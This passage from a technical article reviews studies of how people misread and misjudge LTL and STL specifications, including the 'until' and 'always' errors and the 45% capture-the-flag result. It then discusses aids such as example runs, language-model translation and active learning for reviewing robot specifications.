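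The analysis also assumes familiar conditions, so these figures don't measure whether the guard would notice fog, snow or a doorstep at dusk. A guard based on the network's own activity might fail in those conditions along with the network. Separate distance and light sensors have their own errors, but they don't rely on the image model to detect when it is unreliable.

### How people misread temporal formulas

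People have to find omissions in the stated intent, usually by reviewing the specification. This requires them to work out what the formula means and think of situations in which a run could satisfy it and still be unacceptable. The available studies measure these two skills to different degrees.

Greenman and colleagues studied the first. In 2020, 90 students wrote and answered questions about LTL, which the researchers used to design three later rounds. Participants translated short formulas into English, translated English sentences into formulas, and judged whether particular traces satisfied a formula. These are the shares of wrong translations:

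| Participants | Formula into English | English into formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers, 2021 | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students thinking aloud, 2022 | 24% | 47% |

The most common mistake in writing formulas was to leave out "always". If the delivery company writes hail → F stopped instead of G(hail → F stopped), the rule covers only a hail at the first step, and the robot can ignore everyone who hails it later. When reading formulas, about half of the students surveyed in 2021 misunderstood "until". They thought φ U ψ could hold even if ψ never happened, so they would say that "loaded U delivered" holds for a robot that drives around with its parcel until the episode ends.

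The questions concerned coloured lights on a panel, or the engine, door and headlight of a toy-like locomotive. The labels were exact, and participants did not have to consider what a sensor might miss or what else could happen in the world. The study therefore measured errors in reading and writing formulas, not the ability to foresee such problems.

*Right or Wrong* (2024) also examined how people write specifications. It analysed novices' answers to exercises and found that only 24% of LTL submissions were correct. About 15% were strictly too permissive, so they allowed every run they should have but also let some bad runs pass. These figures count submissions, so they aren't directly comparable with Greenman and colleagues' results.

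### Judging what a specification allows

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, set a task closer to a designer's review. They recruited 62 adults from a general volunteer pool and from formal-methods research groups, and explained a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding red agents, which never moved. Each participant saw 30 game positions, each with an STL specification for blue's movements, and had to choose one of three answers:

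- Every plan that satisfies the specification wins the game.
- No plan can satisfy the specification.
- Some plan satisfies the specification but lets blue lose.

The average score was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Choosing among the three answers at random would give about 33%. But half of the specifications in the question pool were valid, so a person who always chose the first answer would expect to get 50%.

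Participants tended to approve specifications, so they usually judged valid ones correctly but misjudged those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped once they found one winning plan, without checking for losing ones. They also reanalysed Greenman and colleagues' data on traces and found a similar bias towards saying that a trace matched its formula, though participants did better on that task.

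Participants who were more familiar with formal methods tended to score somewhat higher (a correlation of 0.28). But the 13 who rated themselves as familiar were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

Participants in this study had to understand the rules and imagine a plan that would satisfy them and still lose, so we can't tell from a wrong answer which skill was lacking. The researchers presented some specifications as formulas, some as indented English and some as decision trees, and found no significant difference in accuracy. Unfamiliar symbols are therefore unlikely to explain most of the errors, though a reader of the English version can still misunderstand "until".

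Researchers could separate the two skills by asking the same people to judge whether a given losing plan satisfies the specification and to find a losing plan that does. A participant who can do the first but not the second has understood the formula but failed to foresee the run. The game would still be easier than reviewing a delivery robot, because its rules list everything that can happen and every position is exact. Siu and colleagues' participants didn't have to imagine physical details such as a tray sticking out above a bumper.

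The 45% may not apply directly to professional reviewers. The task was new to everyone, a mistake cost at most a small bonus, and specialists in formal methods don't necessarily practise checking specifications by hand. Siu and colleagues don't treat the score as an estimate of performance in real validation work. But the result does undermine the assumption that readable formulas make review reliable. They looked at 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed or assumed that temporal-logic specifications were interpretable, and none had tested this on people other than its authors.

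### Showing reviewers runs instead of formulas

Siu and colleagues recommend showing example runs alongside a specification and asking people to choose between several specifications instead of approving one. They also suggest training reviewers to look for ways to break rules, as auditors do.

*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) uses language models to turn requirements written in ordinary language into formulas. To help non-specialists check the results, the models also write short explanations that connect each part of a formula to the original wording, and the paper discusses drawing formulas as timelines. These aids address misreading, but they need testing with people before a company relies on them, because plain English didn't significantly improve accuracy in the capture-the-flag study.

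*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a program that spares the user from reading formulas. The program keeps a large set of candidate formulas, finds a run on which they disagree, and asks the user whether that run is acceptable. It then eliminates the candidates that contradict the answer. The user doesn't have to understand operators like "until" or imagine the run, but the program can only ask about differences that its propositions can express.

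If the program shows only labels, the user can't tell the street run from the acceptable delivery that has the same trace. A user who sees a video of each will accept one and reject the other, and the designers will learn from this contradiction that their labels lack a distinction they need.
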